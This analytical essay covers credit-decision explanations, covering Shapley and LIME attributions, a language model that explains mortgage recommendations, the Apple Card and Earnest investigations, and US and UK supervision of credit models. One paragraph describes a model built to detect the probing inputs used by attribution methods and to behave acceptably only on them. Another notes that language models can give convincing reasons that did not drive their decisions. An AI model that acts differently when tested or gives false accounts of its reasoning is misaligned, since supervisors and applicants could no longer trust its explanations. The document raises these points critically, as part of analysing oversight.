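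A counterfactual explanation would show the applicant directly how a change would affect her estimate. Shapley shares divide the estimate she received among the model's inputs and are not designed to predict the effect of a change.

A lender using the Shapley method still has to choose which applicants to compare her with, and that choice determines which of the two rankings of the scorecard it gets. Where points add up, each Shapley share is the applicant's points minus the baseline's. If the baseline is the average of all applicants, the shares are −15 for credit use and −25 for credit history, so credit history ranks first. If it is the average of those who barely passed, the shares are −35 and −20, so credit use ranks first.

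### When explanation methods disagree

LIME, which fits a simple model around the applicant's case, can produce different shares from the same four estimates. If it gives nearly all its weight to her own case and the two cases that each differ from hers in one respect, the simple model has to match risks of 24%, 12% and 14%. It therefore assigns 12 points to credit use and 10 to credit history.

These shares correctly predict what happens if she fixes either problem alone, but if she fixes both, they imply a risk of 2% when the model's estimate is 10%. The Shapley shares add up to the total change but don't predict the effect of fixing one problem alone. One lender could report "8 and 6" and another "12 and 10", and both could be describing the same model accurately.

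These methods leave more room for error with real models, because they often have to approximate. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) draws on earlier critiques to argue that small changes in the inputs can change the attributions and that someone can deliberately manipulate them. LIME and the common Shapley methods test a model on altered versions of an applicant's data, some of which look unlike any real applicant's. A developer could in principle build a model that detects these artificial cases and decides them on acceptable grounds, while using other grounds for real applicants. A supervisor who receives only the attributions would not notice the difference.

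Some researchers hope to replace lists of numbers with written explanations. Cheng and colleagues trained a language model on American mortgage applications to recommend approval or denial and explain why, with one version for loan officers and another for consumers. Loan professionals rated its explanations as more relevant to risk than those from the same model without this training, and consumers found them clearer and easier to act on.

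These ratings show that readers liked the explanations, but a clear and polite explanation can still be false. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that language models can write convincing reasons that did not drive their decisions. Their model writes its explanation before its recommendation and receives a reward when the recommendation is correct. This should encourage it to mention relevant facts, but it doesn't show that those facts caused the recommendation. A recommendation counts as correct if it matches the original lender's decision, so the model could learn to defend that lender's past mistakes fluently. A lender that copied such text into a refusal notice would still have to establish that the reasons were accurate.

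### What readers infer from a chart

An accurate explanation can mislead readers who draw conclusions it does not support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied this in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), using a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a Shapley chart, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same.

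The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. But when the researchers asked about something an explanation did not show, the participants rarely noticed and made up a rule for working it out. Four of the nine used the Shapley chart to predict what would happen if an input increased. One of them reasoned that inputs with negative contributions must be too low and should go up. Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important, although they were only part of the smallest change that would have altered the result.

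Showing all three explanations side by side did not reliably help, even though together they contained every answer. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people, each of whom saw either the Shapley chart or the curve. Some questions could be answered from the explanation, and for the others the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Among people who had only the explanation and a short note about it, those who saw the curve recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable questions. Those who saw the Shapley chart recognised 28.7%, and they correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from it.

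Other participants first practised with a chatbot. One version told them when the explanation could not answer their question and why. This raised recognition of the unanswerable questions to 49.7% for the chart and 34.3% for the curve. A second version, the Explanation Navigator, also gave another explanation that did answer the question, and raised the figures to 65.7% and 60.6%. Participants took the test without the chatbot.

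Some of the improvement may come from extra practice, since people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study. But the two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time and still differed. The chatbot groups also did better on the answerable questions about the Shapley chart, so participants did not simply learn to answer "cannot tell" more often.

The participants considered fictional applications, and most had little knowledge of AI, so the study does not show how often a trained reviewer would make these mistakes. It also did not test American refusal notices, which contain even less information than a chart. A notice that gives "number of accounts" as a reason does not tell the applicant whether she has too many or too few, so she has to guess. Many people would probably guess without realising it, as the participants did. Adding "too many" would be easy for the lender,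 but the commentary does not require it.

### Models that need no separate explanation

One response is to use a model that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 critique Cheng and colleagues cite, argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models rather than complex ones explained afterwards. If the model is a table of points, the lender takes the reasons from the same table that produced the score. The lender doesn't need a second model to approximate the first, so the explanation can't be a bad approximation.

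The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less accurately, which can hurt applicants as well as lenders. A table that only added the separate effects of the applicant's two problems would put her risk at 16%, not 24%. But a readable model can include a few interactions. For example, it could start at 10%, add 4 points for high credit use and 2 for a short history, and add another 8 if the applicant has both. It would reproduce all four of the complex model's estimates, and the lender could tell her plainly that the combination accounted for most of the increase in her estimated risk.

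This would not work with hundreds of interactions, since nobody could read the table. The accuracy a lender would lose by keeping the table short depends on its data, so it should build both kinds of model and compare them before deciding it needs the complex one. If the difference is small, the readable model seems the better choice, because it makes the notices easier to get right and lets a reviewer see what the score has left out.

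Readable models do not solve every problem. The scorecard was as simple as a model can be, yet it produced two different rankings. Our applicant's points were also wrong because they were calculated from a defective record.

### True reasons and good reasons

"Use of credit" is a true reason for refusing our applicant, in the sense that Regulation B requires, because she scored few points for it and the missing points kept her below the cutoff. The lender could send her that reason and comply with the rule on accuracy even though she does not use most of her available credit, because the rule concerns what the lender considered, not whether the information was right.

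The reason's usefulness depends on what she can do with it. She can ask the credit agency to add the missing limit and apply again, but she can do little about a short credit history. A lender that wanted to help could choose the more useful of two accurate reasons, as long as it did not leave out a principal one.

A justifying reason has to show that the refusal was sound. "Use of credit" fails this test because the reviewer would have approved her if he had known the true limit. The commentary does not require a justifying reason. It requires a lender to disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. This makes sense for a rule about honesty, because a lender allowed to name only persuasive factors would be tempted to hide the others. But an accurate notice can therefore reveal a poor reason without giving anyone the power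 to reject it.

The gap is especially important for discrimination. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, as PYMNTS reports. A notice that lists "rental history" might be true even if that factor mainly separates one ethnic group from another. Under the old effects test, an applicant could have argued that the lender needed a good justification for using it. An unequal effect alone no longer establishes a breach of ECOA under the CFPB's 2026 rule, so the lender has less need to defend the factor, though it must still disclose it to the applicant.

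## The Apple Card and Earnest investigations

A refusal notice describes one decision, so the applicant can't see from it how the lender treated everyone else, but a public investigator can demand the lender's data, policies and internal messages. New York's financial regulator used this power to investigate the Apple Card after customers complained that it gave women lower credit limits. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination. The Massachusetts Attorney General also used this power to investigate the student lender Earnest, and alleged that the company had relied on a discriminatory criterion, let employees override its model without rules and given applicants wrong reasons for refusals. Earnest denied the allegations and settled.

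### The complaints about the Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Advertisements described it as "created by Apple, not a bank". But Goldman set the credit policy, made the lending decisions and managed customer service, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share most of their property. *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019) reported that dozens of people described similar experiences, among them Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose limit was ten times his wife's.

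Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, the wife in the first case, had already tried customer service. In *About the Apple Card*, Heinemeier Hansson (2019) recalls that representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score". She had never paid late, and her score was higher than her husband's, but the representatives gave her no explanation and no way to make her case. The bank also made new customers wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms.

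After the tweets, a manager told her her limit would rise to match her husband's, again without any real explanation. Goldman re-reviewed both couples' files, raised both women's limits within days and dropped the six-month wait.

It is not clear who employed the representatives. Before the launch, Fortune (2019) reported that Apple's staff would take calls and pass disputes to Goldman. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman, which concerns later problems with the card, cites a board presentation that described this as the bank's first large-scale outsourcing of a customer contact centre. Goldman had reason to hurry, since Apple could seek $25 million for each 90-day delay the bank caused. The New York regulator concluded that pressure to launch on time had made matters worse, and that the bank seemed unprepared for customers surprised by their terms.

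### What the New York regulator found

The department looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally judging people by a prohibited characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact, which the old "effects test" covered, is the unequal effect of a neutral policy.

Its staff read several thousand pages of records and interviewed complainants and other witnesses. They also ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the launch to the first complaints. The regression estimated whether outcomes differed between groups after allowing for other recorded differences. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of either kind of unlawful discrimination.

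The bank also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as income, debt, missed payments and use of credit. None of these was unlawful, and the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's policy. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records. For example, only one might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several cards and the other a single card.

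This is fairly strong evidence that Goldman did not apply different standards to women. It would be stronger if the department had published the size of any remaining difference and the factors it allowed for. The report also doesn't explain how the department determined applicants' sex. Carey Halio, the head of Goldman's retail bank, said in a statement quoted by Cult of Mac that the bank did not know applicants' sex when they applied.

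The New York State Department of Financial Services did not treat its finding as proof that access to credit is equal. Lenders may lawfully use income and credit history, but both can reflect past discrimination. A lender that builds a model from old lending data can unintentionally carry that bias into new decisions.

### Who could explain a limit and who could change it

The bank had not given its front-line staff the reasons for its decisions, so a representative could not explain one to the customer, even though the bank could explain them to the regulator. This was a more immediate problem than the one the customer suspected, a "black box" model whose results nobody can explain. German advisers who see only a red light are in a similar position to the representative.

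According to the department, the law requires lenders to explain refusals to applicants but not the amount or terms of the credit they grant. A customer with a very low limit could therefore receive less explanation than someone the bank had turned down.

The representatives lacked two of the four conditions of effective oversight, access to the relevant facts and the power to change the outcome. The manager could at least deliver a new outcome, but gave no reason for it. The increases are also hard to reconcile with the finding that the original decisions followed the bank's policy. The bank may have found grounds for a higher limit in the second review, in which case the six-month wait had been delaying useful corrections, or it may have made an exception because the complaints were famous. The department did not say which. Heinemeier Hansson suspected an exception and wrote of the "weight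 and guilt" of her privilege.

Apple and Goldman later put a general explanation of credit decisions on the card's website. In June 2020 they also started Path to Apple Card, a programme that gives some refused applicants a list of steps, such as reducing their card debt or paying overdue balances. The bank approves those who complete the steps. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. The programme improves on an ordinary counterfactual explanation because the lender commits to the result. But it is for people the bank refused, so it would not have helped a customer who wanted to know why her limit was low.

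### Earnest's scorecard and its underwriters

Earnest mainly makes and refinances private student loans. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* that records its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out what investigators said they found at the company. No court has tested these allegations, and the settlement is not an admission.

Applications generally passed through two screening stages before receiving a risk score. These included "knockout rules", which refused anyone who failed a set requirement. Until June 2023, one such rule refused non-citizens without a green card, the American permit for permanent residents, regardless of whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleged that this risked discriminating by national origin.

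For refinancing, Earnest began with a points-based scorecard. Its staff had chosen inputs and weights that they expected to predict default, and a higher score brought a lower interest rate. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often a school's former students default on their loans, so an applicant could lose points because other people from the same school had defaulted. The Attorney General alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants.

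The allegations against Earnest also concerned human discretion. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. But until 2018, underwriters (the employees who assessed applications) could allegedly override the model on both approval and price. They had five pages of factors but no guidance on how to weigh them, and no established practice for recording exceptions. For example, an underwriter might offer better terms to someone with a job at a leading law firm, even if their score indicated a higher rate. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different outcomes, and staff worried in internal chats that colleagues were misapplying adjustments.

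These underwriters had the power that the Apple Card representatives lacked. But when an override went unrecorded, nobody could check whether the underwriter had corrected a mistake or acted on a prejudice. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the underwriters' preferences could have affected applicants whom no underwriter ever saw.

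### Refusal reasons from a drop-down menu

When Earnest employees refused an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons for the denial notice from a drop-down menu. Versions of the menu left out some or all of the educational inputs, such as the Cohort Default Rate and the school's rank, although these could lower an applicant's score. The Attorney General alleged that employees picked another reason when the real one was missing.

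Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When this failed to produce a specific reason, the company sent the application to an employee to work out why the model had refused it, but gave the employee no insight into the model. Involving a person could not make the notice more accurate, because the employee could only guess.

### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, which the Attorney General may pass on to consumers but does not have to. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) emphasises the alleged failure to test the models for unequal effects. Most of the new duties concern testing and records:

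- Earnest must set up an algorithmic oversight team under a chairperson who is responsible for its work, and let any employee report concerns about bias without reprisals.
- It must test its models and knockout rules for fair lending every year, and again after events such as the introduction of a new model.
- It must document human as well as algorithmic decisions, keep the records for at least four years and control how underwriters override scores.
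- It must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and that it can check every reason on every refusal notice.
- It may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate, school rank or the green-card rule.

Earnest must review its own compliance, correct any faults and report to the Attorney General, then report again every year for three years.

The record-keeping duties look especially useful. For each application, Earnest must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used it, and the outcome. An investigator could then see whether a refusal came from the model or from an underwriter who departed from its prediction. The company must also keep the repayment history of the loans it grants.

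### Who had to answer

In both cases, the company that made the credit decisions had to answer for them. Goldman explained the Apple Card limits to the New York regulator, and Earnest answered to the Massachusetts Attorney General. No individual employee had to answer publicly in either case. The Earnest settlement releases the company's employees and officers from civil claims by the Attorney General over the conduct it covers, though it does not bind anyone else. The new chairperson will be responsible for the testing inside Earnest, but the company must provide the reports. This is close to Bovens's description of holding the organisation to account and letting it sort out responsibility internally.

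That seems fair to the staff in both cases, because the Apple Card representatives had not set the limits and not all of Earnest's employees had chosen the menu they worked with. It is less satisfying when applied to the managers who did make such choices, because neither document identifies them.

Wozniak thought Apple should share responsibility for the credit limits, and customers could easily think of the card as Apple's. The New York investigators obtained records from Apple but treated the lending decisions as Goldman's.

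Apple had designed the part of its Wallet app that customers used to dispute card transactions. A second CFPB *Consent Order* (2024), against Apple, found that the company had failed to send disputes on to Goldman. The order against Goldman found that the bank had mishandled many of the disputes it did receive, and had wrongly reported hundreds of customers to credit agencies before resolving their complaints. Goldman neither admitted nor denied these findings. According to the CFPB, Apple paid a $25 million penalty, while Goldman's order required a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million for customers.

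These orders were about billing, not credit limits, but they show that a regulator can hold a technology partner responsible for its own part in a product without treating it as the lender.

### Patterns that one decision cannot show

An accurate explanation of every decision would not necessarily have revealed discrimination. Suppose a lender's scorecard takes points away from applicants whose schools have high default rates, and the lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups:

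| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants from high-default schools | 100 | 300 |
| Applicants refused because of the school factor | 40 | 120 |
| Share of applicants from high-default schools refused because of it | 40% | 40% |
| Share of all applicants refused because of it | 4% | 12% |

The lender could send all 160 refused applicants the same true reason, "default rate of school attended", and none of them would learn from it that the factor excluded three times as many people in Group B. A reviewer who read all 160 files wouldn't learn this either, unless the files recorded each applicant's group and the reviewer compared outcomes across groups.

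Among applicants from high-default schools, the scorecard refuses 40% of each group because of the factor. A regression that controlled for the school's default rate could therefore find no difference between the groups, even though the factor itself produces the gap. The Apple Card finding about women and men with equivalent credit characteristics has the same limitation. It is good evidence that the bank treated similar applicants alike, but it cannot by itself show whether one of those characteristics put women at an unjustified disadvantage. The department also concluded that there was no unlawful disparate impact, but it published too little of its analysis for outsiders to check how it dealt with this problem.

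A gap between groups does not prove that a factor is unjustified. The school's default rate might predict repayment well, or the lender might be able to predict it just as well with another input that excludes fewer people in Group B. Finding out requires repayment data and a comparison of alternative models, and no applicant has either.

Explanations of single decisions can still help an investigator decide what to test. If many notices cited a school's Cohort Default Rate, someone who knew that the two groups tended to attend different schools would have reason to look further. This works only if the notices are accurate. Someone counting the reasons on Earnest's notices might never have suspected the Cohort Default Rate, because employees could not select it when the menu of reasons left it out.

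Individual cases can also suggest a pattern that the wider data do not support. A large gap between spouses' credit limits is a good reason to investigate, but the couples who complained were not a random sample. Husbands with lower limits than their wives may have been less likely to see the gap as discrimination or to attract attention online.

The CFPB's 2026 rule makes this kind of testing less likely at the federal level, but states can still investigate under their own laws. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate violated the federal Act and, separately, that it was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. The new federal rule would make the first claim harder to bring, but the second does not obviously depend on the rule.

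## How American and British supervisors assign responsibility inside a bank

In the Apple Card and Earnest cases, the companies answered to public authorities, but outsiders never learned which managers had made the disputed choices. Bank supervisors ask who inside a bank is responsible for a model and who can stop it, ideally before it has done any harm. American supervisors describe the jobs that need doing and largely let each bank decide who does them. British regulators require banks to name the senior managers responsible for each part of the business, and can fine a manager personally for doing too little to prevent a breach of the rules.

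### The jobs around a credit model

Banks call this work model risk management. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, set out its standard form in April 2011, in guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. They wrote that a model can cause harm either because it contains errors or because the bank uses a sound model for a purpose it does not suit, such as scoring car loans with a scorecard built on credit card accounts.

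Under the 2011 guidance, a bank kept an inventory that recorded each model's purpose and the date of its last test. People who had not built the model and had no stake in its success validated it. They examined whether its method and inputs made sense, monitored whether it kept working as conditions changed, and compared its predictions with what happened.

The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed, because the business could otherwise ignore a validator's report. Under the guidance, a challenge's effectiveness depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. These overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues later set for an effective overseer. Influence is a form of power over the outcome, competence helps a person grasp the relevant facts, and good incentives make fitting intentions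 more likely. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time would fail the test, however skilled she is. The American test therefore covers intentions, which the EU's AI Act leaves out, but it applies to people who check the model, not to the employee who reviews an application.

The table shows how banks usually divide the work and what each role could do if the agency's records lacked some customers' credit limits.

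| Role | Usual task | Possible response to missing credit limits |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner, such as the head of card lending | Decides to use the model and answers for the results | Refer applicants with no recorded limit to a reviewer |
| Risk function, including the validators | Tests the model independently and can restrict its use | Measure how many records lack a limit and how far this lowers scores |
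| Internal audit | Checks whether the owner and the risk function did their work | Ask for evidence that the validators tested for missing data |
| Board and senior management | Set the bank's policy and the amount of risk it accepts | Ask for regular reports on mistaken refusals as well as defaults |

The table does not list the reviewer, although he may be the first to notice the problem. He needs a way to report it to the owner. Otherwise he and his colleagues will correct the same error one file at a time, and only in the files they see.

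### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The new text keeps the main parts of the old one. It still covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, who is responsible for what, and how to deal with vendors' models, according to the OCC bulletin that introduces it, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

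The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new definition of a model covers only complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes without such theories. The scorecard in the earlier example would probably still count, because its developer derived the points from statistics on past accounts. A rule like Earnest's green-card requirement probably would not, even though it settled applications before any model scored them.

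The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Most American banks are much smaller, and state agencies supervise about 79% of all banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examining AI.

The agencies also state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance. The 2011 text was formally only guidance too, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that it was in effect a rule, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

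The federal rule on the use of guidance, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, lets examiners cite guidance as an example of sound conduct and criticise practices that could harm consumers or endanger the bank. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but could fault it for relying on an untested scorecard.

Such criticism has become harder to make. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* describes an August 2026 rule that directs examiners towards issues that materially affect a bank's soundness or its compliance with the law. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticism. A data error that wrongly refuses a few hundred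 people a year might never look material to a large bank.

The OCC (2026) explained the April change as a way to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. The change may also benefit applicants. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, observes that the old guidance was about the danger of bad models, while the new guidance also covers the danger of not using models. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation, argues that machine learning can reduce mistaken refusals as well as bad loans, although it makes models more complex to manage. If so, validation rules that keep a bank on a cruder scorecard lead it to refuse some creditworthy applicants.

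The most disputed change is that the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions in pursuit of a goal. A machine-learning model that only calculates a credit score is still covered, but a language model that reads a loan file and recommends a decision, like the one Cheng and colleagues trained, is not. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes the regulators for excluding AI from the rules just as banks were building it into lending. This criticism overstates the gap for credit scoring. The agencies said they would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

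### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's own examiners, partly filled this gap on 4 November. A recent executive order introduced "super intelligence" for what the American government used to call artificial intelligence, so the term does not imply that banks are using machines more capable than people.

The OCC lists credit decisions first among the activities the framework covers. But according to a footnote, the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the framework is more applicable to generative or agentic models. A conventional scorecard therefore falls mainly under the April guidance. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

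The framework has sixteen components under six headings, including control, oversight and resilience. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the two that matter most for responsibility.

The component on human control covers people both in the loop and on the loop. It usefully specifies that someone on the loop has the "practical ability" to intervene as well as the authority. An employee who is allowed to stop a refusal but learns of it only after the letter has gone out lacks that ability. How closely people need to be involved may depend on the consequences of the decision, how easily the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts and how many cases it handles.

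Under the accountability component, the board and senior management may decide how much AI risk to accept, name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and receive information about the important uses. An inventory and formal approvals at key stages may support this. The structure resembles that of the 2011 guidance, but the word "may" makes each step optional.

The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's list of relevant factors includes effect on customers, reversibility, autonomy, data sensitivity and explainability. An AI agent that refuses loans without review would rate as higher risk on autonomy and effect on customers. It might rate as lower risk on reversibility, since the bank can approve the loan later, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat she wanted to buy. Because the method is only illustrative,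 two banks could reasonably put the same system in different tiers.

None of this binds the banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Many probably will anyway, because it shows what an examiner might ask about.

### Consequences and transferred agency

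The OCC's main principle is that a bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much power to act the bank has given the system. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

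This makes good sense for lending. A rule that refuses everyone who scores below 560 takes one line of code but decides applications without any human involvement, while a powerful language model that summarises files for an analyst leaves the decision to the analyst. A supervisor who concentrated on the language model because it is new and hard to explain would overlook the rule that actually decides applications. The rule that failed the man with the severance payment in the German study was just as simple.

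Transferred agency can be difficult to measure, though. If the analyst reads only the summary, and the summary omits the severance payment, the language model has largely determined the outcome even though the analyst formally decides. The CJEU dealt with this problem by asking how strongly a lender draws on a score. To apply the OCC's principle properly, an examiner would have to find out how analysts use the summaries, because their job descriptions would show only who has the authority to decide.

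The principle also fits poorly with the scope of the two American texts. A fixed refusal rule may be too simple to count as a model under the April guidance, and the November framework mainly covers generative and agentic AI. Ordinary supervision of a bank's credit policy still covers the rule, but a bank could have careful controls on its scorecard and its language model and much looser ones on the cutoff between them.

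### The objections of Better Markets

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's main objections.

Phillip Basil, the group's director of economic growth and financial stability, said that the framework omits the basic supervisory principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. The framework's accountability component does mention both, but it lists things a board may do without stating that the board must answer for the result, so Basil's objection is fair in substance. Better Markets (2025) had already argued that boards bear ultimate responsibility for a bank's safety, in support of an earlier FDIC proposal for enforceable governance standards.

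The OCC would probably answer that it wrote the framework to supplement existing governance rules, and that a handbook for examiners is the wrong place to impose duties on banks. It has separate governance guidelines for large banks in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). These advise a bank to have its own risk governance framework if its risks differ substantially from its parent company's, so that decisions by the parent's board do not endanger the bank.

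This answer depends on the governance guidelines, which the OCC proposed in December 2025 to apply only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. The proposal would weaken governance standards as part of a wider deregulation of big banks, according to a letter of objection to the OCC on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). If the OCC relaxes the guidelines and the framework stays optional, fewer texts will set out what a bank's directors have to answer for.

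Basil also called the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and does not require banks to set a separate limit on AI risk, but the accountability component suggests that boards may set such a limit. These statements are compatible, since a bank can set a limit that isn't required, but a board would learn little from them about what its supervisor prefers.

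The group's other main objection is to credit refusals that nobody can explain. If a lender cannot give the reason, asked Evan LeFlore, who leads the group's work on AI, "how can a bank claim its processes are credible?" According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the compliance component of the OCC's text, AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but its complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. A bank must therefore still state its reasons for a refusal.

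The week before, Better Markets had called for guaranteed explanations of all adverse credit decisions made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. Lenders must already explain refusals, so the audits would probably change more. Someone has to check whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and Earnest's drop-down menu showed how easily the two can differ.

### Named managers in the United Kingdom

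A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had avoided accountability for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. This was the problem of many hands that Bovens describes. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to other consumer lenders since December 2019. Two regulators enforce the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees whether banks are sound.

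The regime has three layers. Senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief risk officer, need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts, and the firm must submit a statement of responsibilities for each of them. Certified staff, the next layer, are people who could do significant harm to the firm or its customers, and the firm must confirm their fitness every year. The FCA has a category of certified staff for people who approve trading algorithms, but no equivalent for credit models. Basic conduct rules, such as a duty to act with care, apply to nearly everyone else, including the loan reviewer.

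A senior manager's statement becomes important when something goes wrong. Under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator can take action against a manager if it shows that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

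The regulator can hold a manager responsible for a wrong refusal of credit only if it proves that the firm broke a rule and that the manager's own conduct fell short of the required standard. The burden of proof is on the regulator because Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably.

American supervisors can also punish individuals. The OCC fined John Stumpf, the former head of Wells Fargo, $17.5 million in 2020 over the bank's sales practices. But American investigators usually have to work out afterwards who was in charge of what, whereas British regulators already have a record of this. In Bovens's terms, they start with the people at the top but judge each person by what he or she did. This seems fairer than blaming whoever was nearest to the decision, though the accountable manager may know very little about how the model works.

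### What reasonable steps could mean for a credit model

No senior management post exists specifically for AI, so each bank has to assign responsibility for its models to existing posts. Under model risk management principles in force since May 2024, the PRA expects banks with permission to calculate their capital needs with their own models to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. The head of retail lending may still be responsible for how the business uses the scores. The two managers' statements of responsibilities need to make clear which of them can take a faulty scorecard out of use.

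Under its enforcement policy, the FCA considers, among other things, what a manager knew or should have known and how well they supervised work they had delegated. Suppose a validator tells the head of retail lending in January that missing credit limits are lowering some applicants' scores. If she asks how many people are affected, has their cases referred to reviewers and follows up on the repair, she has probably acted reasonably even if some applicants are still wrongly refused. Her conduct would be hard to defend if she filed the report and did nothing until complaints arrived in December. Both outcomes assume that the bank's treatment of these applicants breaks a rule.

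If nobody had told her, the outcome would depend on whether she should have asked. She need not be able to recalculate a score, but she should know that the bank buys its data from an agency and that such data contain errors. A manager who asked only about defaults would have missed an obvious question about mistaken refusals.

Managers remain responsible for overseeing a model that their bank buys from a vendor. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the supplier. The case did not involve credit scoring, but a manager who accepts a vendor's assurance that a scorecard works, without asking for evidence, takes a similar risk.

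The FCA said in September 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the senior managers regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked it to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI. The request is sensible. The regime's requirement to take "reasonable steps" is flexible enough to cover any technology, but a manager approving a credit model would want to know whether an annual validation report is enough.

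### Answering for one decision and for the system

Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, doubt that accountability should rest on having a human in the loop. They consider it more important to retain overall accountability.

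A made-up month at the lender in the earlier example shows why they might think so. Suppose 400 applicants have no credit limit on file, and each loses 40 points as a result. Of these, 80 score between 520 and 559 and the lender refuses them automatically, although their correct scores would have sent them to a reviewer. Another 60 score between 560 and 619 and reach a reviewer. The remaining 260 would get the same result without the error.

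Even a perfect reviewer can help only the 60 people whose files he receives, and he has to notice the missing limit in each file. The manager responsible for the system can help all 140 with a single change, either by having every applicant without a recorded limit referred to a reviewer or by having the data corrected.

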